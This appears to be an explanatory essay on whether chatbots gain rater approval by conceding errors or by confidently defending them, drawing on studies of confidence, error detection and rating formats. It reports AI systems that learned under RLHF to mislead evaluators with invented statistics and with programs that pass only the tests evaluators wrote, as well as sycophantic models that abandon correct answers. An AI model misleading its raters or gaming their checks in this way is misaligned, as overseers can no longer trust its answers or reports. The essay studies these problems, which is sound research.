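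In one live experiment with 518 people, a customer service agent wrote "helo" for "help" and "talking" for "taking". Participants rated how human the agent seemed on a seven-point scale. It scored 4.07 when it corrected the typos, 3.50 when it left them and 3.45 when it made none, so typos alone made no difference. When participants knew that the agent was a chatbot, correcting a typo raised its score from 2.53 to 3.25. The rise was much larger, from 3.14 to 4.97, when they had no information about what it was. Agents that corrected a typo also seemed more helpful in some of the experiments, though not in the first.

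These results provide little evidence about the Deledda example. A typo doesn't mislead anyone about the booking or the prize, and participants didn't treat it as a sign of general incompetence. Admitting an error has no disclosure effect when everyone can already see it and nobody cares about it. Bluvstein and colleagues write that it is unclear whether their finding extends to incorrect information, and that people may prefer a more machine-like agent for tasks such as looking up facts. That preference would remove the advantage in tasks where it would be useful.

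### How a concession goes wrong

An apology can be too general to count as a concession. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) quotes a 2023 ChatGPT reply that apologised "if my previous response was unclear or did not meet your expectations", which fits any complaint and admits no error. In another example, a user opened a new conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that a wrong answer some days earlier had cost $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" and then asked what the topic had been, so it had apologised without knowing what the mistake was or whether it had made one.

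Repeated apologies can make a chatbot's later concession less convincing. Magnus and colleagues describe a user who asked Meta's Llama model for links to its sources. Llama refused and apologised for any inconvenience. When the user asked why, it cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a source, then repeated the apology. After the user objected that this made no sense, Llama said instead that its training data contained no web addresses. It added that it had no insight into the policy and admitted that it shouldn't have mentioned copyright. Only this last reply conceded anything, and by then the user had heard three apologies and two incompatible explanations, and had little reason to believe the second.

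This kind of inconsistency could spoil an honest concession too. A model that firmly answers Deledda and, one turn later, firmly answers Lagerlöf shows that its firmness means little. Raters who know the answer will see an improvement, but others may see a model with no settled view, much as onlookers did when someone changed position on a matter of opinion. Sticking rigidly to a position is risky too. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed a social issue with a chatbot before discussing it with another person. Chatbots that consistently opposed participants' views tended to lower their trust, yet participants were more likely to change their minds afterwards. So people may distrust a chatbot for disagreeing even when its arguments persuade them. These discussions were about opinions, and neither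 side had a wrong answer to take back.

Tone can also spoil a concession. Among people who rejected an empathic apology in the Alice experiment, about 14% complained of unnecessary information, and a few called the reply patronising, grovelling or falsely emotional. Few people made each complaint, but all the complaints concern the words around the admission. A reply such as "You're right, my answer was wrong. Selma Lagerlöf won in 1909" gives these critics little to object to, and a short explanation of the mix-up might please the larger group that likes to know what happened.

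### Can a chatbot apologise at all?

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbot apologies are "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for the truth. If they are right, the apologies that raters reward are empty.

Magnus and colleagues start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Its twelve features include accepting responsibility, feeling sorrow or guilt, and committing to not repeating the wrong. A bank's recorded apology for a delay has almost none of these features, and they think a chatbot's apology does no better, however warm its wording. This alone shows only that chatbots can't make the best apologies, but they also claim that chatbots can't apologise at all, for two reasons. First, apologising is doing something with words, as an umpire does in calling a play, and it requires first-person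 attitudes that a chatbot lacks. Second, people who accept an apology assume that the speaker is accountable and can credibly commit to behaving better.

They also consider the defence that users could treat the apology as a useful fiction. They think this defence works for factual claims. A friend can tell you to look up from Orion's belt without believing in a giant hunter, because the fiction directs you to real stars. In the same way, a user can treat a chatbot's sentences as testimony and check them against the world. But pretending that a chatbot is sorry directs the user to nothing outside the chatbot, and only adds to the fantasy that somebody is there.

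Even if a chatbot's "I'm sorry" is meaningless, a rater can still have good reason to value "I was wrong". "My answer was wrong, it was Selma Lagerlöf" is a claim about the prize and about the chatbot's earlier answer, and it needs no remorse. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that chatbot claims can serve as testimony. They also allow that apologetic wording could inform users if a chatbot apologised more for graver mistakes and did not apologise when it had made none.

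The second of those conditions is the demanding one, because an admission informs people only if the model makes it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a share $w$ of challenged answers are wrong, and the model concedes a fraction $c_w$ of those and a fraction $c_r$ of the right ones. The probability that a conceded answer really was wrong is

$$\frac{w\,c_w}{w\,c_w + (1-w)\,c_r}.$$

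Suppose, for illustration, that $w$ is one half. If the model concedes 90% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, 90% of its concessions are correct. If it concedes every challenge, only 50% are correct, and the user learns nothing from a concession about whether the answer was wrong.

Apologetic wording is a weak signal by this standard, since Alnasser and colleagues found that models often apologise without changing their claim. If raters reward apologies whether or not the first answer was wrong, training will raise $c_r$ along with $c_w$, and users will learn less from each concession.

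## Does confident insistence win approval when raters cannot check the answer?

Raters who can't tell whether an answer is right have to judge it by other signs, and one of the easiest to notice is how sure the model sounds. A model that takes back its claim about Grazia Deledda usually sounds less sure than one that repeats it. People tend to favour confident advisers when they can't check the advice, but turn against them once it proves wrong. Which reaction matters more depends on $q$, the probability that a rater detects an error, and in some experiments raters caught only a minority of errors. Most of this evidence concerns first answers, whereas a rater judging a model that insists after a challenge has also read the objection.

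### Confidence as a stand-in for accuracy

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment it also affected how many correct predictions students thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

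Relying on confidence is reasonable if people usually sound surer when they have better grounds. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people presume this until they see evidence of how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy. The presumption is less safe for a chatbot. When Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, used a language model to write test messages, they noticed that by default it left out words such as "might" and "possibly". If a model gives right and wrong answers in the same flat tone, a rater can learn very little from the tone.

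*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) used a guessing game to separate confidence from accuracy. Participants estimated people's weight from head-and-shoulders photographs, saw a fictional adviser's estimate and then revised their own, earning lottery tickets for accuracy. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average and cautious ones 30%. Each adviser was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. In the second of two studies, with 377 people, some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and some never learned. Others could buy this information for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

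Participants who never learned the truth rated confident advisers 3.54 out of 5 for credibility and cautious ones 3.20. They moved their own estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's, compared with 60% for a cautious one. Whether the adviser was right made no difference to either result. Participants who knew that a confident adviser was right gave a higher credibility rating, 4.41.

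Participants also checked less often when the adviser was confident. Those who had to pay for the information bought it for about 13% of photographs, compared with about 32% when the adviser was cautious. The simple model treats $q$ as fixed, but this result suggests that a confident reply can lower it. A defence of Deledda might therefore gain approval both because it sounds right and because fewer raters look her up.

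### When the error comes out

Once people learn that a speaker was wrong, they find a confident speaker less credible than a hesitant one. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes two experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. When the key witness made no mistake, students found an absolutely sure witness more credible than a hesitant one. When the witness got the time of a thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half, they found the hesitant witness more credible. In the second, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident and at first believed the more confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible. The researchers' own paper, *Calibration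 trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), concludes that people infer how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy.

Sah and colleagues found the same reversal among participants who learned the truth for free. These participants rated the credibility of confident but wrong advisers at 2.39 and that of cautious but wrong advisers at 2.98. The gap was almost the same in the first study, which had 184 participants (2.23 against 2.84).

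An adviser gained 0.34 points by sounding confident when participants never learned the truth, and lost 0.59 points when they learned that the adviser was wrong. By a rough calculation, a wrong adviser therefore gains by sounding confident as long as fewer than $0.34/(0.34+0.59)$, or about 37%, of people find out. This compares confident first answers with hesitant ones. The cautious advisers never took anything back, so the comparison doesn't show how people would rate a concession.

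In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) suggest that people punish misplaced confidence because they accept a confident speaker's message on the strength of the reputation the speaker has staked on it, and think less of the speaker if it is false. In three of their experiments, a confident and an unconfident adviser gave the same advice. Participants were more likely to follow the confident one, but trusted the unconfident one more after learning that the advice was bad. In two experiments, participants who had followed an adviser for seeming confident also lost more trust than those who had followed one for seeming competent. So a rater who believed the Deledda answer because the model is usually right might forgive the mistake more easily than one who believed it because the model sounded certain.

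The penalty depends on what the speaker committed to. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had 444 people choose a partner for a paid game of recognising emotions in faces. Some read written statements from two candidates, one who claimed to have done better than the vast majority in a practice round and one who admitted to having probably scored below average. Others saw no such claims and watched videos in which one candidate sat expansively and spoke firmly while the other looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average.

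| How the candidate showed confidence | Chose the confident candidate before the scores | Chose the confident candidate after the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Written claim | 68% | 40% |
| Posture and voice | 69% | 67% |

A similar experiment with 201 people gave much the same pattern. Tenney and colleagues attribute it to plausible deniability. A boast about one's score is easy to prove false, whereas a loud voice isn't a claim about anything. A wrong answer such as "The first was Grazia Deledda" is much more like the boast, so a model that insists on it should lose heavily with raters who look it up. Fluent prose and tidy formatting may work more like voice and posture and keep their appeal after the error is discovered, though this is only a guess based on experiments on people.

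In two experiments, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, found that confident speakers who turned out to be wrong regained trust if they had strong evidence, while those who turned out to be right lost trust if their evidence was weak. They give the example of a witness who identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. A model that correctly insists on Selma Lagerlöf but gives no reason could therefore lose trust, while one that defends Deledda with an impressive citation could regain it, at least until somebody checks the citation.

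### How many errors do raters catch?

Early studies of chatbot ratings found that people missed many errors, and that an assertive tone made them miss more. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five language models to answer in various styles, including cautious and authoritative ones. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked factual errors in the replies and could use Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 replies. The last column below divides the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers'.

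| Style | Replies with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Rough share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The shares are crude estimates of $q$. The crowdworkers may have marked some correct replies as wrong, so the true shares may be lower. But Hosking and colleagues appear to have combined several people's judgments of each reply by majority, so a single rater may catch errors that the majority misses. The difference between styles is too large for these problems to explain easily. Cautious replies contained fewer errors, partly because they were shorter, yet crowdworkers marked more of them as wrong.

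Raters may not penalise errors much even when they notice them. In a related experiment, different people scored the overall quality of replies, and factual errors lowered those scores far less than refusing to answer did. A rater might see "I was wrong about Deledda, but I don't know who it was" as a kind of refusal and score it lower for that reason. More assertive replies also tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although good replies may simply sound more assertive. When the same people checked for particular errors before giving an overall score, the errors correlated more strongly with that score, so a developer who asks raters to look for mistakes first would probably raise the penalty for defending a wrong answer.

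Training on approval can make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after training them on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

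The passage models learned either from judgments on similar questions or from users' general preferences between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the students' habit of trying a few easy cases. Wen and colleagues published the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers not accepted, before training | After training |
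|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments on similar questions | 59% | 35% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | 70% | 52% |

These are upper estimates of $q$, because evaluators who were exactly 50% sure counted as not accepting the answer. On the passage questions, evaluators caught fewer than half of the trained models' wrong answers, which is worse than chance. They weren't putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

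Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points in the three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. The models that answered questions about passages became better at arguing for wrong answers, using invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. One program failed about three-quarters of the full set of tests but passed every test the evaluators tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often, so the reward was the main cause.

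In the simple model, conceding scores higher than persisting only if evaluators recognise a large enough share of errors. The experiments on pitches and on the chatbot Drew put that threshold between about 50% and 67% for a concession that includes the right answer. Before training, evaluators recognised 53% to 70% of errors, so a concession had a fair chance of scoring higher. After training, they recognised 30% to 52%, and persistence would usually have scored higher. On these numbers, a language model that learns to argue well for its mistakes could also make conceding them less worthwhile.

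Both studies used models that are now old. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are plausibly subtler, and ordinary raters may catch a smaller share of them. In the 2026 experiment where an assistant kept arguing for wrong answers, it persuaded people 56% of the time on the first trial. This gives a more recent estimate of $q$, about 44%, if everyone it failed to persuade had recognised the error.

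### Who checks the answer

A rater can raise $q$ by looking things up, but many people don't. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Some questions were hard, such as which country has the most forest per person. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

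Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Their prior trust in chatbots and similar attitudes affected that decision more than anything about the answer itself. If raters divide in the same way, $q$ is close to the share of habitual checkers among them, and a developer could change it by recruiting different people. This seems to conflict with Sah and colleagues' finding that confident advice discouraged checking, but the two experiments varied different things. Yazan and colleagues gave participants either a warm or a neutral chatbot and didn't set out to vary how certain it sounded.

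Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when they came from the warm chatbot. A model that defends Deledda warmly might therefore fool more raters than one that does so coldly. Participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search didn't. But participants chose how to check, so this difference may exist because more capable people preferred a second chatbot. One of the correct answers also changed soon after the experiment, when Guyana overtook Suriname as the country with the most forest per person.

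Self-reports suggest that people check AI answers inconsistently. TELUS Digital, a company that works on AI training data and evaluation, polled 1,000 US adults who regularly use AI assistants. According to eCommerceNews' *Study finds 'Are you sure?' rarely improves AI replies* (2026), 88% had personally seen AI make mistakes, but only 15% said they always checked answers against other sources. Another 30% usually did, 37% sometimes did, and 18% rarely or never did. People probably overstate how often they check because checking sounds responsible, and 69% of respondents said that checking important information was their own responsibility.

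### When sounding surer doesn't help

More confidence doesn't always make a reply more convincing. Wu and colleagues asked 304 people how strongly they believed a statement, showed them an AI's message about it and then asked again. Half of the statements were factual claims and half were opinions. The messages varied in detail and in confidence. Low-confidence messages included phrases such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence ones added words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones just stated the point.

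Detailed messages with medium confidence changed beliefs the most overall. Highly confident messages moved people's beliefs towards the AI's position, but were less likely to make them switch sides. On the Nobel question, "The first was Grazia Deledda", with a few facts about her, might therefore persuade more people than "I am absolutely certain it was Deledda". But people were more likely to move away from the AI's position when it sounded unsure.

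The AI was always right about the factual claims, so Wu and colleagues didn't test whether confidence helps a wrong answer. They did find that people can resist a correct one. Agreement with the AI on factual claims rose from 63% to 80% after people read its messages, so one judgment in five was still wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because the researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Some participants also misread which side the AI was on. If raters make the same mistakes, some will mark down a model that correctly defends its answer about Lagerlöf.

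These results differ from Price and Stone's, in which students preferred the more extreme adviser. This may be partly because their moderate adviser gave less extreme odds, whereas Wu and colleagues' medium messages contained no hedging. The audience may matter too. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The forecasts were about finance, product performance and sport, where some doubt is appropriate. The preference seems to disappear when the matter looks certain, such as who won a past Nobel Prize, so reflective raters might not reward hesitation on such questions.

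### Insisting after a challenge

A rater who sees only a model's confident first answer, with no other information, can judge only whether it sounds right. If the model defends that answer after a challenge, the rater has two claims to choose between, and the model has had a chance to reconsider. Either difference could affect how well the confidence heuristic works.

In the car accident study, participants had to choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other, and at first they believed the more confident one. A model's insistence should therefore work best on a rater when the user objects tentatively, for example by asking "Wasn't it Selma Lagerlöf?" It should work less well when the user states flatly that Lagerlöf won in 1909, because the user then sounds as sure as the model and has given a date that anyone can check.

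A challenge probably also makes raters more likely to look the answer up. Sah and colleagues' participants checked more often when the adviser sounded doubtful, and a user's objection also raises doubt. The detection rates above come from unchallenged answers, so they may be too low for defended ones. In the staged Facebook argument, where one side cited scientific papers, between 41% and 71% of readers recognised who was right.

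On Vullioud and colleagues' account, a model that repeats the answer Deledda after a challenge has committed itself more than one that named her once, so raters who discover the error should punish it more. The entrepreneur who refused to correct his forecast lost support, which fits this account. Raters who don't discover the error may notice only the extra confidence.

Conceding is also difficult with these raters, because they can't tell whether the new answer is any better. The TELUS Digital poll gives a rough idea of how often users question an assistant and see it change its answer. About 60% of respondents had asked an assistant something like "Are you sure?" at least a few times, and 14% said that it had changed its answer. Those who had seen a change judged it as follows.

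| Verdict on the new answer | Share |
|---|---|
| More accurate | 25% |
| About the same as the original | 40% |
| Couldn't tell which was correct | 26% |
| Less accurate | 8% |

Each of these figures could easily be off by several points, because they come from between about 84 and 140 people, depending on whether the 14% refers to everyone or only to those who had challenged an assistant. The respondents relied on memory, and nobody checked whether the new answers were right. Some answers may also have changed only in wording, which would explain why so many people saw no difference.

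TELUS Digital tested four models on 200 maths and reasoning questions with single correct answers, then followed up with prompts such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong". When asked whether it was sure, Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its correct answers and fixed some wrong ones, but GPT-5.2 abandoned some correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often kept its answer when asked whether it was sure, but changed it more readily when told it was wrong, even when it had been right. People who use several chatbots will have seen them both correct mistakes and abandon right answers, so they have some reason to be unsure when a model changes its answer.

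If raters resemble the people in the poll, a corrected answer will earn less than the simple model assumed. If only a quarter of raters see that the new answer is better, and only they give it a point, its average value, $v$, falls from 1 to 0.25. With the other invented values unchanged, the share of raters who must recognise the error for conceding to score higher than defending rises from 25% to about 44%. A rater who knows that Lagerlöf won in 1909 would give full credit for the correction, but the raters most easily fooled by a confident defence are also the least able to recognise a good correction.

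## How does the rating format change which response wins?

A rater who reads only the model's defence of Grazia Deledda may never suspect a mistake. A rater who sees that defence next to a reply that says "I was wrong, it was Selma Lagerlöf" knows that one of the two must be wrong. The two replies could therefore rank differently depending on whether raters see them separately or side by side.

Raters can score a reply by itself or choose between two replies to the same challenge. Developers can also use thumbs-up clicks from the person who raised the challenge, or ask for one score for the whole conversation. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of conceding and defending in any of these formats, so the table uses the simple model and its invented values. Each figure is the minimum share of raters who must be able to recognise the error from the defence alone for conceding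 to do better.

| Format | What the rater judges | Concession without the right answer | Concession with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply alone | The reply | 50% | 25% |
| Side by side | Two replies to one challenge | 33% | 33% |
| Thumbs-up | The reply to the user's own challenge | 50% | 25% |
| Whole conversation | The first answer and the reply together | 71% | 57% |

### One reply alone or two side by side

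Scored alone, the defence benefits from every rater who misses the error. Side by side, the concession tells those raters about it. Suppose a share $q$ of raters would recognise the error from the defence alone, and reading the concession convinces a share $a$ of the others. Both groups pick the concession, because they see one reply correcting a mistake and the other repeating it. The remaining raters think the model was right the first time and pick the defence. The concession wins most of the votes when

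$$q + (1-q)a > 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{0.5-a}{1-a}.$$

If the concession convinces a quarter of the raters who would have missed the error, it wins when more than a third of all raters would have spotted the error unaided, as in the table. If it convinces more than half of those who would have missed the error, it wins even when nobody would have spotted it unaided.

Raters also doubt the concession more when they see the responses side by side, because a confident reply contradicts it and some will decide that the conceding model merely gave in. With the invented values, a concession that names Lagerlöf does better side by side than alone only if it convinces more than a third of the raters who would have missed the error.

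Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people can reverse their preferences when they judge options separately instead of together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Students who saw only one tended to offer more if it looked new, though the evidence for this difference alone was weak ($p = 0.1$).

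Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see a torn cover. A concession is like the torn dictionary in that it has an obvious defect but better contents.

The pattern also appears when one group chooses and another gives scores, a common difference between developers' formats. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment about settling a dispute with a neighbour. When participants saw two settlements together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% found the equal split more acceptable.

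The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. People can see which of two dictionaries has more entries by comparing them, but a rater who sees two names still has to work out who won the Nobel Prize. A concession that gives the dates of both prizes should therefore gain more from the side-by-side format than one that just swaps the names.

Raters who score replies one at a time may still compare them because, as Hsee and colleagues point out, someone who judges options in sequence can remember an earlier one. A paid rater who reads a reply admitting the mistake about the prize will be harder to fool with a defence of Deledda five minutes later.

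### Raters who know which reply is false

The calculation assumes that everyone who recognises the error prefers the concession. That may be wrong when the concession offers nothing else. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events. In one reply, ChatGPT admitted that it might not know the answer, and in the other it gave a false one. Participants were told that one reply contained false information, but they still chose the false reply in 69.6% of 355 comparisons.

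If raters felt the same about "I was wrong about Deledda, but I don't know who it was", that reply would lose by about 70 to 30 even if every rater knew that Deledda was wrong. But the chatbot in the experiment was admitting ignorance, with no earlier error to take back. Nobody had objected to the false answer either, so choosing it didn't mean rewarding a model for arguing with a user who was right. Participants also commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted it didn't know something, which doesn't fit their choices very well.

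A concession that names Lagerlöf should do better because it gives the rater an answer. The experiment is mainly a reason for caution about bare concessions, and it suggests that the table's 33% threshold for them in side-by-side comparisons is too optimistic.

### What preference data reward

The best-known early study of this question is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. According to Alnasser and colleagues, it found sycophancy throughout models trained with human feedback and traced it partly to biases in human preference data. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* similarly concludes from the study that replies agreeing with the user can win in such data without being more truthful.

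Evaluators who prefer agreement also tend to favour a model that concedes to a user who is wrong, which models in 2023 did very often. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, so its concessions gave users almost no evidence that an answer was wrong. In one of the study's examples, an assistant correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India when the user doubted it.

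Newer models resist pressure better, though the tests differ. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* questioned GPT-5.4-mini's answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?" The model changed its answer wrongly in 4.2% of cases when told to put accuracy first and 15.4% when told to agree with the user. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, its final accuracy was 81.9% under the first instruction and 8.7% under the second. With neither instruction it was 59.6%, so the model still often gives in after ordinary training.

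Rater guidelines can have the opposite effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told raters to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones and to search the internet when unsure, which should raise $q$ and favour the concession about Lagerlöf. It also told them to prefer replies that push back on a question with a false premise, so a rater who doesn't search could mistake the user's objection for a false premise and reward the defence.

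Raters may also compare a concession with replies other than a defence. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) collected two correct answers to each of 50 maths and reasoning questions. In each pair, one answer visibly changed course and the other did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, preferred the answer that did not change course in a substantial majority of pairs, whether its instructions were detailed or minimal.

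If people have the same taste, they could rate "Selma Lagerlöf won the prize in 1909" above "I was wrong, it was Selma Lagerlöf". Training would then teach models to correct themselves silently, and inattentive users might not notice that the answer had changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters not to penalise a change of course, even an unnecessary one.

Choices between two replies also don't show how much better one is, as scores do. Suppose raters like a defence one point better than a concession in two conversations about trivia, and like the concession five points better in a third, where the error would have cost the user money. Conceding wins by an average of one point on scores, but defending wins by two votes to one. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from comparisons, there is some goal for which the trained model falls well short of the best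 one available, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Adding a small number of scores, such as flags on especially bad replies, can limit the shortfall.

Developers sometimes infer the strength of a preference from how often raters disagree, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. This works poorly for factual disputes. A 60–40 split over Deledda and Lagerlöf may show only that 60% of the raters knew the answer, and reveal little about how much the others would have minded being misled.

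### When a model is the judge

Developers also use language models to judge replies, and format changes their verdicts too. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and selected cases where a model's answer conflicted with another model's. They then showed the first model the other's full argument in one of two ways. In one, a user presented the argument as an objection to the model's answer. In the other, the model saw both answers together and had to say which was more accurate.

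| The model's first answer | Accepted the argument as a user's objection | Accepted it side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 66.4% | 55.7% |
| Right | 45.2% | 31.1% |

All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini accepted an argument more often when a user raised it as an objection than in a side-by-side comparison. Side by side, the models accepted fewer good arguments, but their acceptance of bad arguments fell further. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad arguments was 24.6 points side by side and 21.1 points when a user objected. The most persuasive objection was a bare assertion such as "The answer should be C", which models accepted 84.5% of the time, but the gap for these objections was only 17.1 points.

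These models were answering questions, while a judge scores someone else's reply. A judge that reads a transcript in which the user insists on Lagerlöf is between these two settings. It may correctly favour the concession, but partly because the user sounded sure. The side-by-side figures also suggest that these judges would have recognised a wrong first answer only a little more than half the time, about the share a concession needs to win a vote. Current models would presumably do better on the same questions.

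Kim and Khashabi also noticed that the models seldom apologised. The models dropped or altered their original reasoning to fit the objection, which is closer to a silent correction than to a concession.

### The user's thumbs-up

A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down sees one reply, as does a rater scoring it alone, but the user starts with more information. Someone who writes that Lagerlöf won in 1909 already believes the model is wrong, so $q$ is close to 1 before the reply arrives, and a concession wins on conduct alone. If the user objects only tentatively, $q$ may be no higher than it is for an outside rater.

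Clicks are also optional. A user who believes the defence may move on without clicking, while an annoyed one has a reason to click, so users who noticed the error are probably overrepresented in the clicks a developer collects. This would also favour conceding.

Developers can use what users write after a chatbot's reply as feedback, as well as clicks. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) sorts these messages by whether the user repeats the request, corrects the chatbot, says it is wrong without explaining why, asks for something that was missing or thanks it. The objection about Lagerlöf is negative feedback on the first answer, and the user's next message is feedback on the reply to that objection. The user is likely to thank the chatbot if it concedes and to correct it a second time if it defends its answer. These messages have the same weakness as the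 clicks behind OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, because a concession also pleases a user who is mistaken.

### Which turn gets the credit

When raters judge only the last reply, as they normally do, the original error doesn't affect which response wins, because it comes before both the concession and the defence. Training on these ratings teaches the model how to respond to a challenge, but not how to answer correctly the first time.

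A score for the whole conversation changes this because the rater must also judge the first answer. Suppose the rater scores both turns and averages them. A rater convinced by the defence gives both turns 6. One who spots the error gives the first answer 3 and the defence 2, for an average of 2.5. A concession that names Lagerlöf earns 5, but everyone who reads it lowers the first answer to 3, so the average is 4. If $q$ is the share of raters who notice the error, conceding now wins only when $6 - 3.5q < 4$, or when more than 57% notice. If the concession doesn't give the right answer, the threshold is 71%.

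Later turns may count for more when evaluators score a whole conversation. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), crowdworkers judged each of a chatbot's turns and then scored the whole conversation. Their judgments of later turns generally predicted the final score better. A possible explanation, according to the study, is that people remember the end best. If the last reply made up three-quarters of the score, the threshold for a concession with the right answer would fall from 57% to 40%.

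In a longer conversation, a concession could also reduce the credit a rater gives to the correct answers. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets together preferred the larger one, which included all the intact pieces in the smaller set. A rater who scores a single conversation is like the people who saw one set. Ten good answers and an admitted mistake may leave a worse impression than ten good answers and a mistake the rater never noticed.

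The policy discussions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* are the closest experiment to whole-conversation rating. Each of 200 participants discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one version of the AI, for up to seven exchanges per topic, and then rated it. On a five-point scale, the version told to keep its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason scored 0.78 points lower on respect than the ordinary version, a bigger gap than on satisfaction or trust. But the versions told to agree with users did no better than the ordinary one on any of the three.

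This suggests a limit to how much a model gains by giving in more often. But the topics were matters of opinion, and the study can't separate the effect of disagreeing from the effect of a cooler tone.

When a developer scores a whole conversation, the training algorithm usually credits every part of it equally. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes training in which an AI agent talks to a simulated user and earns 1 if the final state of a database is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm gives every word the agent wrote the same credit, so useful questions, errors and later repairs count the same.

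If the Deledda conversation ends well because the model conceded, this method reinforces both the wrong answer and the concession. If it ends badly, the method discourages both. Feng and colleagues found the same problem in arithmetic puzzles, where training penalised both the failure and the words admitting it.

One remedy, proposed in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, is to credit each turn separately, based on how the user reacts next. *EIBench* (2026) does something similar for emotional conversations. Its simulated user's mood changes after every reply, and the training rewards replies that leave the user less upset or more willing to engage, whatever the final outcome. In a factual dispute, this would score the first answer separately from the recovery, but it would also reward a model that calmed the user by giving up a correct answer.

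In *InterMT* (2025), human annotators scored each round of a conversation, then scored the complete conversation and chose the better of two. Experts checked the results and sent back work with low agreement. With this format, an annotator could give the Deledda answer a low mark and the concession a high one, but this takes far more labour than collecting one score.

### Scoring the admission separately

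The disclosure effect penalises a concession because one score covers both the answer and the admission, so developers have tried scoring them separately. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions, in which a model answers and then writes a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. The wrong answer "Deledda" loses the same amount whether or not the model admits the mistake, so hiding it gains nothing. The trained models seldom failed to report misbehaviour.

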